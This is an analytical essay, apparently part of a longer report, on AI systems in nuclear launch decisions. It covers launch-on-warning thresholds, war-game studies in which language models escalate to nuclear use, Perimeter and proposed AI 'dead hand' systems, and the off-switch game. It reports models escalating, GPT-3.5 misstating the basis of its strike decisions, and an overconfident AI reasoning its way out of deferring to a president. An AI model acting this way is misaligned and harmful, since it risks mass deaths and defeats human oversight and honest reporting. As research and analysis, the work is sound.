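Leaders can also take a reversible step between launching and doing nothing, such as putting bombers on alert. But the other side, having done nothing to provoke the alert, may respond by raising its own alert level. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes how this could start a spiral in which the first side takes the other's reaction as confirmation of its original false warning. Waiting with forces on alert could therefore produce misleading evidence as well as useful evidence.

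### Objections to using expected value

Nobody knows *B* or *C*, and the answer depends almost entirely on the ratio between them. That ratio depends partly on whose deaths a government counts. If it counted everyone a nuclear war might kill, and the generations who would never be born, it could easily put *C* at a million times *B*. At that ratio, two alarms in the worked example would not justify a launch, even in a crisis and with truly independent sensors. The calculation would then amount to a ban on launching on warning, and adopting the ban directly would be simpler.

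A launch threshold also requires a more precise estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack than any feasible amount of testing could provide. If the threshold is 99.0%, for example, the decision can depend on whether the probability is 98.9% or 99.1%.

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under *minimax regret*, the decision-maker picks the choice with the smallest possible maximum regret, where regret is how much worse the outcome is than the best choice would have produced. The largest possible regret from launching is *C*, and the largest from waiting is *B*, so the rule is to wait whenever *C* is greater than *B*, even if *p* is 99.9999%. That is normally a good reason to reject the rule, but the rule looks more reasonable here because a broken computer can produce a figure that high.

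A nuclear strike would kill huge numbers of people who had no part in the decision to attack, and someone who thinks such killing is always wrong will reject the launch at any probability. A person who accepts expected values might still doubt that *B* is positive. Once enemy missiles are in flight, the threat of retaliation has already failed to deter the attack, and carrying it out will not stop the missiles. Retaliation might destroy weapons that the enemy has kept in reserve, but it might also only add to the deaths.

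A defender of launch on warning can reply that an enemy responds to a country's policy, so a government known to decide by expected value would deter fewer attacks. This is a serious argument, but assessing it still requires an expected-value comparison, because a lower threshold for launching might deter some attacks and would certainly cause more mistaken launches.

Any policy that allows launch on warning implies some threshold for how likely an attack must be to justify launching. A president who would launch after two alarms has in effect judged that the harm of a mistake is small enough to accept at those odds. Writing down the estimated odds and harms at least lets other people see that judgment and dispute it. Giving a machine one set of these estimates and letting it act on them without any further check would be much more dangerous.

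### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

Most AI systems can make some mistakes without doing serious harm. Paul Christiano, who proposed the narrow definition of alignment, calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters very much, and people care only about the system's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but its engineers can retrain it on the new cases before the mistakes add up to a catastrophe.

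Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let *ρ* be the most that any single decision can change the outcome, *k* the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining can take account of a result, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the system's total loss, compared with that of an aligned system, within a fixed multiple of:

*ρ × k × √T*

Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision keeps shrinking. After a million decisions, it is on the order of a thousandth of *ρ* × *k*. But this is reassuring only if *ρ* × *k*, the damage the system could do before anyone retrained it, is small compared with everything at stake.

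The Space Force's filter for false missile tracks mostly meets this condition. If it keeps a false track, an operator wastes a little time, and engineers can add the track to the training data. Discarding a real launch would be more serious. An automated launch is the furthest from meeting the condition. Here *ρ* is roughly *C*, the harm of a nuclear war, and the first mistaken launch would do all the damage before anyone could use it to improve the system.

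The distinction between low and high stakes also shows how much a good objective can achieve on its own. Christiano uses the low-stakes case to set aside the problem of unfamiliar conditions and concentrate on giving a system the right objective. When the stakes are low, a good objective solves most of the problem, because engineers can correct the remaining errors by retraining. A launch system with a perfect objective would still have to respond correctly the first time it met a new kind of fault.

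People can lower the stakes of an AI system's decisions without changing its software, because the stakes depend on the situation they put it in. A system that can only recommend a launch has lower stakes than one that can fire, provided that people actually examine its recommendations. Low stakes don't guarantee safety, however, since many small decisions that people don't understand can add up to great harm.

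### How language models act in simulated crises

A language model advising a government would probably not work out a threshold. Researchers have put such models in imaginary crises and recorded how far they escalate.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the first of these experiments. In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, most of them even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons.

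GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model tested without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, 2024) took this as a sign of how much alignment training matters. The training evidently helped, but the models that had it still escalated.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a war game that had no nuclear options. 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated teams hardly argued, and describing the players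 as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Some of the escalation in these early experiments was easy to reduce. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Making its answers less random cut its average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated its nuclear strikes. They tested only one model, with ten simulations for each change, but the result suggests that how much a model escalates depends a lot on how people set it up.

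The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in a tournament of 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

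The table gives the share of each model's games in which its actions reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

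GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully isolate the deadline's effect. Still, this is one of the more worrying results for nuclear warning, where a decision is always due within minutes.

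Payne's game also included random accidents. After a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program sometimes replaced it with a more escalatory one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, criticises this rule and the way the study counts its results. According to the post, an accident had a 5% to 15% chance of occurring and could only raise the action, by one to three steps. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games.

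Three of the models' actions reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because of the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised both to the maximum. GPT-5.2's 14% in the table therefore consists entirely of accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once, and no other model chose it.

Payne acknowledges this in several places in the paper but elsewhere describes GPT-5.2 as "willing" to reach the highest level, and some footnotes wrongly record all-out war as the model's choice. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary published the same day as the paper, says that strategic bombing happened "a couple of times by accident, just once as a deliberate choice". Payne does not seem to have replied publicly to the post itself.

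The criticism is right about all-out war. The rule may also have turned some milder choices into tactical nuclear use, which would make the figures for tactical use too high. But it doesn't account for GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline, because an expanded nuclear campaign was already an extreme choice.

The 95% figure has also caused confusion. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied it to threats, while AI Frontiers wrote that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. Payne reports 95% for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and also for games with tactical nuclear use. Both figures are shares of games, not of the models' decisions. According to the forum post, no model used tactical nuclear weapons or anything stronger in more than 11% of its actions.

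The difference between games and decisions helps explain why Payne's results differ from those of a much larger study. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the part on escalation, a model read a short scenario and chose whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten it in 8% to 22%.

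An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 47% of games. That is half the rate Payne found. The rest may come from the accident rule, or from playing to win against an opponent that was also escalating.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of them a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Such inconsistency is hard to defend, because a president who asked the model for advice might get a different recommendation by asking again. Answers also varied by country. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10% for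 the United States, though this could reflect real differences in strategy.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had a model advise the only nuclear power in a board game that removed almost every reason for restraint. The opponent could not retaliate, there was no chance of a false alarm, and the rules did not penalize deaths. A launch won immediately, so an adviser concerned only with winning would recommend one every time.

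GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in all 30 English-language runs of a scenario in which their side was already winning comfortably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 in none, so something outside the rules apparently influenced these two models' decisions. When Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese, Sonnet's rate fell to zero. In a separate test with the English prompt, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The facts of the game were the same, so whatever served as Sonnet's threshold for launching depended heavily on the language it reasoned in.

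AI Frontiers objects that games like these are unrealistic because no political leader would let a machine make a nuclear decision or follow its advice against their own judgment. Jensen and colleagues do not support using language models to make nuclear decisions either, but they are concerned that the models could still influence the assessments and options that reach leaders.

### How models react to a false warning

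Escalation games mostly measure how a model responds to moves an opponent has really made, so they do not test how it reacts to faulty sensors. The accidents in Payne's game come closest, because the other side sees an escalation without knowing that it was unintended. But the other side has still observed a real action and misjudged only the reason for it, much as the Russian radar crew in 1995 correctly detected a rocket. The models tested by Jensen and colleagues had no option to ask for more information, which is the obvious response to a doubtful warning.

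*Age of LLM* (2026), a test based on a strategy game, includes an early-warning signal. The signal could appear only while a player could see an enemy missile silo, and it never appeared in any recorded match. The loser therefore received no warning in any of the 46 matches that ended in a nuclear launch, and we don't know whether a warning would have led the loser to fire back.

Tao's experiment comes closest to a direct test. It put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis the model received 25 warning indicators and, in some runs, a risk assessment supposedly from a specialised military AI. It then estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, the model was told whether North Korea had launched.

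In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested a low risk, but the military AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike. Without the AI's assessment, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 ever launched. When the AI had been reliable in the earlier crises, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. When it had made an obvious mistake in one of them, both launched much less often. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 didn't mention the AI's advice in its explanation and claimed that the indicators themselves showed a high risk. A reader of that explanation would have looked for the problem in the indicators rather than in the AI's advice.

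These are old models, and Tao ran each condition only ten times. The models could also see accurate indicators from working sensors, and the error was in another system's summary of those indicators. A model that received only corrupted data would have been less likely to notice a problem.

Tao also estimated how likely an attack had to seem before each model would strike. The cutoff was about 54% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for GPT-4, so the models acted as if a mistaken nuclear strike were only about 1.2 to 1.6 times as bad as failing to strike before a real attack. The cutoffs could be this low partly because the question was about striking first. Destroying missiles before they leave the ground might save many lives, which would make *B* larger than it is for a launch on warning. But if a system used GPT-4's cutoff for launch on warning, a single alarm in the worked example's crisis would be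 enough to trigger a launch, and about 1 in 11 of those launches would be responses to false alarms.

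## Systems built to retaliate without a new human order

In automated retaliation, a machine carries out a nuclear response to an attack by following instructions set in peacetime, without a new human decision. A government can use such a system to avoid having to judge a warning within minutes. The Soviet Union came closest to building one, and two American writers have proposed an AI version for the United States.

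### How Perimeter works

The Soviet system is called Perimeter. It is also known as the Dead Hand, although some of the people who worked on it used that name for a fully automatic version that may never have existed. Most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with retired officers and engineers. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on Russians who had designed and operated the system, and on US officials who confirmed key details. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* passes on the account of Valery Yarynich, who helped build it. Together they describe roughly these steps:

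1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, turns the system on. Blair says it does this by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors look for ground shocks, radiation and changes in air pressure that would indicate nuclear explosions.
3. If the sensors detect an attack, the system checks whether it can still reach the country's leaders.
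4. If it cannot, a small team in a protected bunker can set off the launch.
5. Rockets carrying radio transmitters take off and broadcast the launch order for about 30 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. According to Blair, the surviving missiles then fire without any action by their own crews.

Accounts differ on how much the team in the bunker decides. Blair describes people who carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else is automatic. Daily Kos (2009), a political blog, reproduces a version in which three or four duty officers use a checklist to confirm that the system is on, that they have lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that there is evidence of nuclear strikes. They then have the authority to launch, which suggests that they could also refuse. A blog is a weak source, but Schwartz and Horowitz likewise write that launch authority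 passes to a lower-level official.

Leaders may also be able to use the rockets directly. Rijmenants (2010), summarising an interview with the former Communist Party defence official Vitalii Kataev, says they could launch the rockets on warning if there was no time for normal procedures.

The best physical evidence comes from a test on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair's sources said the first was a command rocket, which relayed a launch order to the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The test showed that the relay worked, but it could show much less about the sensors because nobody set off a nuclear explosion for them to detect.

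Russian officials have confirmed little beyond the system's existence. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the defence ministry's website gives 1986 as the year it was introduced, and that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. Viktor Yesin, who held that command in the 1990s, later said it had been improved and was working. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed reports that its central component uses artificial intelligence, but considers its capabilities unknown and most published details rumour.

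### The fully automatic version

Soviet engineers also designed a trigger that would have launched the command rockets with nobody in the bunker. Whether it entered service is disputed, and the main evidence comes from interviews that the American researcher John Hines conducted in 1992 and 1993.

Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, told Hines that the automatic system existed. According to the National Security Archive's record of the interview, he said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it, so nobody needed to push a button. Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off. Korobushin replied that the system was off and would be activated only during a crisis.

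Four days later Andrian Danilevich, a retired General Staff officer, said the opposite. He confirmed that the Soviet Union had built command rockets for use after a massive strike. But according to the National Security Archive's transcript, he said the Soviets had rejected the automatic version because it could cause an accidental nuclear war.

In an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), the engineer Viktor Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger and that his superiors had approved it. He said that Marshal Akhromeev, evidently as chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, who had himself told Hines that the trigger existed.

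Surikov's account seems the most convincing, because a designer had little reason to deny that his own system was built. Korobushin may have been describing Perimeter and leaving out the officers. But this isn't conclusive, because Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed, and that the historian Steven Zaloga agrees. They also note that memory fades and is selective.

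The United States also had rockets for broadcasting launch orders, although Hines told Danilevich that a person had to push a button to launch them. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders also had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were much the same, but under the US arrangement officers decided whether to retaliate.

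### The argument for automated retaliation

The case for a system like this has three premises:

- An attack could kill a country's leaders, or cut them off, before they ordered a reply.
- An enemy that is certain of a reply will not attack.
- A machine can make the reply certain.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, applied this argument to the United States. They wrote that new weapons were leaving the president too little time. An expert they quote thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with little warning.

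Their solution was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. The other options they presented were weapons that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and new missiles near enemy territory that would put rivals under the same time pressure and perhaps push them into arms control. They acknowledged that AI has many failures and that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

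O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, argues that the threat of an attack killing US leaders before they could order retaliation had hardly changed. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle would give leaders more time because it is slower than an ordinary missile over a long flight, although its target would be harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo threatens coastal cities but cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. O'Brien accepts that cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten Washington, but says this has been true for decades. These are good objections to the claim of a new emergency, but they don't remove the older danger that a surprise attack could kill the president.

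Guaranteed retaliation would help prevent an attack only if the enemy believed in it. The Soviet Perimeter system was secret for years, and ABC News reports that the United States knew nothing about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts that when the journalist Nicholas Thompson later told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, that the Soviets had built a doomsday device, Woolsey hoped that they had been "more sensible than that". Lowther and McGiffin, however, say that after learning of Perimeter, the United States signalled that it would not directly target Soviet leaders.

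Submarines already make retaliation likely, so automating it adds only a little certainty. O'Brien suggests cheaper ways to add that certainty, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if their government is gone.

A machine that retaliates automatically might remove one source of doubt about retaliation, the possibility that surviving leaders would decide against it. Danilevich said that Soviet officials publicly threatened a full nuclear response to even a single American weapon, but in reality would have met to discuss what to do. An enemy that suspected this might attack in the hope that they would hold back. A machine would carry out the threat even if retaliation no longer served any purpose.

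But a machine that reliably retaliates against real attacks may also retaliate on false warnings. O'Brien points out that an enemy would try to feed the sensors misleading data before a war and attack the satellites and communication lines once it began. Lowther and McGiffin mention the game of Go as an AI success, but a warning system in a war would lack the complete information that Go players have. If its designers made it cautious enough to ignore ambiguous or missing data, it might fail to respond to a real attack.

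In the worked example, which is a rough guide to the tradeoff, an attack would come about once in 190 years in peacetime, while shared faults would make both sensors report a false attack once in 38 years. A machine that fired whenever both sensors raised an alarm would start about five wars by mistake for each attack it could possibly deter.

Switching the machine on only in a crisis makes the case for it much stronger. In the example, an attack during a crisis is 200 times as likely as a false double alarm. If a war started by mistake is about as bad as one started by the enemy, the machine would prevent more wars than it caused as long as it deterred more than 1 in 200 of those attacks. But if false alarms became ten times as common in a crisis, and leaders had overestimated the chance of an attack tenfold, it would have to deter more than half of them, which would be hard when submarines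 already threaten to retaliate.

### The revised American proposal

Lowther and McGiffin answered some of these objections five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). They propose that a new president meet advisers in peacetime, go through possible first strikes and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the stored response closest to the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a stored response and authorise that response. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy.

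The peacetime planning could be useful even without the automatic mode. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president might face the decision for the first time during a real attack. However, a choice made in peacetime might not reflect what the president would want during an attack.

To guard against errors, several algorithms of different designs would assess the data at each step, and the system would pass an assessment on only if they all agreed. If they disagreed, a person would have to step in. This would catch some mistakes, but not those caused by corrupted data that all the algorithms shared. The rule also weakens the guarantee of retaliation, because if the algorithms disagreed after an attack had killed the leaders, there might be nobody left to step in.

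Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI "decision-making authority" because the president chooses the responses. In automatic mode, though, the software would still make the decisions that matter in a false alarm, which are whether an attack is happening and which one it is.

### Waiting for explosions

In automatic mode, the American proposal would launch on warning of incoming weapons, while Perimeter requires nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with leaders. The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 would not have met either of Perimeter's conditions.

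Perimeter may also have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch by mistake, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he died could wait. In one explanation quoted by ABC News, waiting would keep him from making a mistake if the warning turned out to be a flock of geese. Podvig argues on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) that the Soviet Union could not rely on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, and so had to design its command system without assuming that leaders would have enough warning. Korobushin was more confident, saying that radar confirmation still left enough time because a launch order took 13 seconds to reach the silos.

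The conditions don't rule out a mistake, however. A nuclear explosion could come from an accident, a terrorist bomb or a single missile launched without authority. The sensors would detect it correctly but could not show who was responsible. If a third country had attacked Moscow, a system with its missiles aimed at the United States would apparently still have fired them.

Losing contact with leaders is weak evidence that they are dead. In a conventional war, an enemy might bomb or jam communication lines that carry both ordinary and nuclear messages, without intending to start a nuclear war. Leaders would also be most likely to have the system on during such a war.

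The two conditions can also have the same cause. Suppose that a false sign of a nuclear explosion and a total loss of contact each occur once in ten years and last ten minutes. If they are independent, they will fall in the same ten-minute window about once in 5 million years. If 1 in 100 of the false signs comes from an event that also cuts the lines, such as an earthquake or a large conventional explosion, they will coincide about once in 1,000 years. A real nuclear accident near the command centre could also meet both conditions. In each case, the officers in the bunker would be the last protection, if they were free to refuse.

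### Automated threats as a way to win a crisis

Governments might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent into giving way. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear power is hard to believe, because the war would be disastrous for both sides. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Handing the launch to a computer could similarly make a threat more believable by removing the government's ability to back down.

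In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea on British MPs and members of the public. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to attack the Russian forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In a second version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically. The MPs read both versions in random order.

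The explicit nuclear threats worked better than the vague warning. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows the added effect of automating an explicit threat.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
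| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (up 0.6 points) |
| Willingness to give way | Up (20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9%) | No significant change | Up (support for crossing the line about 9 points lower) |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change (up 1.6 points) |

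The second experiment omitted a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Without it, the effect on willingness to give way was not statistically significant, so part of the first result may have come from that stark wording. The MPs also saw the milder version.

Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to give way without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

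In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the findings as showing that automated threats were more credible and more effective. Only the first experiment found both effects, and the 2025 paper calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

The scenario also made the threat unusually credible. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this to an enemy, who might suspect a bluff or a hidden off switch. Backing down in a survey has no real consequences, and only a few MPs would have any direct say in such a decision.

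The experiments provide little evidence about Perimeter or the American proposal, because they tested a threat made to protect an invasion. Perimeter was meant to deter a nuclear attack, and a threat to retaliate against one is already much easier to believe.

Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch systems "incredibly dangerous" and do not recommend them. They study the systems because another government might be tempted to build one. They worry that such a system could malfunction, be hacked or act too fast for people to correct an error. One of their examples is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mainly data that confirmed their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

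They favour international agreements to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that doubt their ability to retaliate after a first strike to be the most tempted by risky automation. They add that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces to keep control among a few trusted people.

An automated threat could also hurt the country that made it. In the first experiment, explicit nuclear threats of either kind made the British public more hostile to Russia, more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that rearmament takes years, while a more frightening threat could immediately help the leader who makes it.

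## What an AI should do when it can only guess what humans want

An AI system in charge of nuclear weapons might have no order to follow when it detected an attack. Its leaders could be dead, cut off, or unable to decide before the missiles seemed due to land. An intent-aligned system would then act on *presumed wishes*, its own prediction of what its leaders would want when they have given no order.

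### Orders, standing instructions and predicted wishes

The person or machine that launches nuclear weapons may be acting on an order given at the time, an instruction given in advance, or a guess about what humans want. In each case, the launcher has to judge something different without help.

| Basis for a launch | Example | What the recipient must judge alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present order | The US president orders a strike | Whether the order is genuine |
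| Standing instruction | A submarine commander opens a letter that the prime minister wrote in peacetime | Whether the conditions for using the letter hold |
| Predicted wish | An AI system works out what a dead president would have ordered | Whether the attack is real, and what the president would have wanted |

Britain uses letters like the one in the table. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The contents are secret, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, putting the submarine under an ally's command, and letting the commander decide.

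The commander can learn from the letter what the prime minister wanted, but still has to establish that Britain has been attacked. One reported check is whether BBC radio is still broadcasting. The commander has time for such checks because an enemy can't easily find the submarine.

Delegated authority leaves more decisions to the person who receives it. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions that let some US commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him, and Perimeter also passed authority down the chain of command. An officer with such authority must judge both what is happening and how to respond, but a leader has at least chosen that officer and set conditions. An AI that acts on a prediction of what humans want has not been given that permission.

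### How a correct prediction can start a war

Suppose an AI predicts that its leaders would want to retaliate if their country were attacked. This may well be true, but it isn't a reason to launch unless the country has been attacked. If leaders would never want to launch without an attack, then:

*chance that they would want a launch now = chance of an attack × chance that they would want to retaliate if attacked*

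Suppose an AI knows, correctly, that there is a 95% chance its leaders would want a launch if an attack were real. In the worked example, a system that wrongly treats its sensors as independent is 99.9% sure of an attack, so it concludes that there is a 95% chance its leaders would want a launch now. The evidence supports only a 16% chance of an attack, so the correct answer is 15%. The whole error comes from the AI's overestimate of the chance of an attack.

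One popular way of defining what an AI should aim for makes this worse. A commenter on Paul Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility* proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew everything relevant that it knows. This makes sense when the AI is better informed, since people often want things only because they have the facts wrong. But if the AI's information is false, the people it imagines share its mistake. An AI that wrongly believes two hundred missiles are coming would imagine a president who believes it too, even if the real president says that the radars show nothing and orders everyone to wait.

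The 95% is doubtful too. Harold Wilson's government had designated Denis Healey to take the nuclear decision if Wilson could not. Healey later said he would not have retaliated after a Soviet attack. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said he would have given the order if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. An AI that had learned what one of them wanted would have been wrong about the other. Leaders can also change their minds, particularly once deterrence has failed and retaliation may only add to the deaths.

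An AI would have little good evidence from which to learn these wishes. No leader has had to decide how to answer a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country. Leaders say in public that they would retaliate, but the threat is meant to prevent an attack, so they have reason to make it whether or not they mean it. According to Danilevich, Soviet officials threatened more than they had decided to do. A model trained on speeches and published doctrine would probably overestimate how willing leaders are to fire.

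### The off-switch game

If the AI can still reach someone, it could ask them what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine designed to help a person would let that person switch it off.

In the game, a robot considers one action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or press the off switch. The action has a value *U* to the human, which may be negative, and doing nothing has a value of zero. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's benefit, but only the human knows *U*.

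A rational human allows the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average weighted by the robot's beliefs. Without asking, the robot can get only the better of acting and doing nothing, which is max(E[*U*], 0). The difference is what it gains by asking:

*value of asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)*

The robot's expected gain from letting the human decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. If the human stops the robot, the action must have been bad, so being stopped is better for the robot than acting. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even if it is highly confident that the action is good.

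How strong the reason is depends on that confidence. Let a launch be worth 1 if the attack is real and −100 if the alarm is false. An AI that is 99.9% sure of an attack calculates as follows:

- If it asks, a rational human allows only the launches that respond to real attacks, which is worth 0.999.
- If it launches unasked, the expected value is 0.999 − 0.001 × 100, or 0.899.
- The value of asking is therefore 0.10.

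The game has no penalty for asking, but a president needs time to answer. If the AI expects the delay to lower the payoff by more than 0.10, a tenth of the advantage of launching early rather than late, it won't ask.

At the correct belief of 16%, launching has an expected value of about −84. Asking first would avoid that loss, so asking is worth about 84 more than launching without asking. That advantage is roughly 840 times the AI's estimate.

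The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs from the worked example. Where launching has a negative value, the AI would hold fire if it could not ask.

| AI's belief in an attack | Expected value of launching unasked | Value of asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | −84 | 0.16 |
| 91% | −8.1 | 0.91 |
| 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 99.9999% | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Above the launch threshold of about 99%, the value of asking shrinks in proportion to the AI's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong, so an AI that reasons this way is least likely to ask about the false alarms it finds most convincing.

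### If the AI doubts the human's judgment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered humans who make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not have an off switch that the child can use, because its task is already clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is carrying it out.

An overconfident AI might decide that the president, like a toddler, is too unreliable to consult. Suppose it expects a human to catch every false alarm but also to block some launches that should go ahead. If the AI is 99.9% sure it should launch, asking is worthwhile only if the human would block fewer than about 1 in 10 justified launches, even if the answer comes instantly. If it is 99.9999% sure, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. Very few people would meet that standard, and a president known to be cautious would seem especially unreliable to the AI.

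This result also appears in later work. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational human wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) finds that deference weakens if the agent is overconfident.

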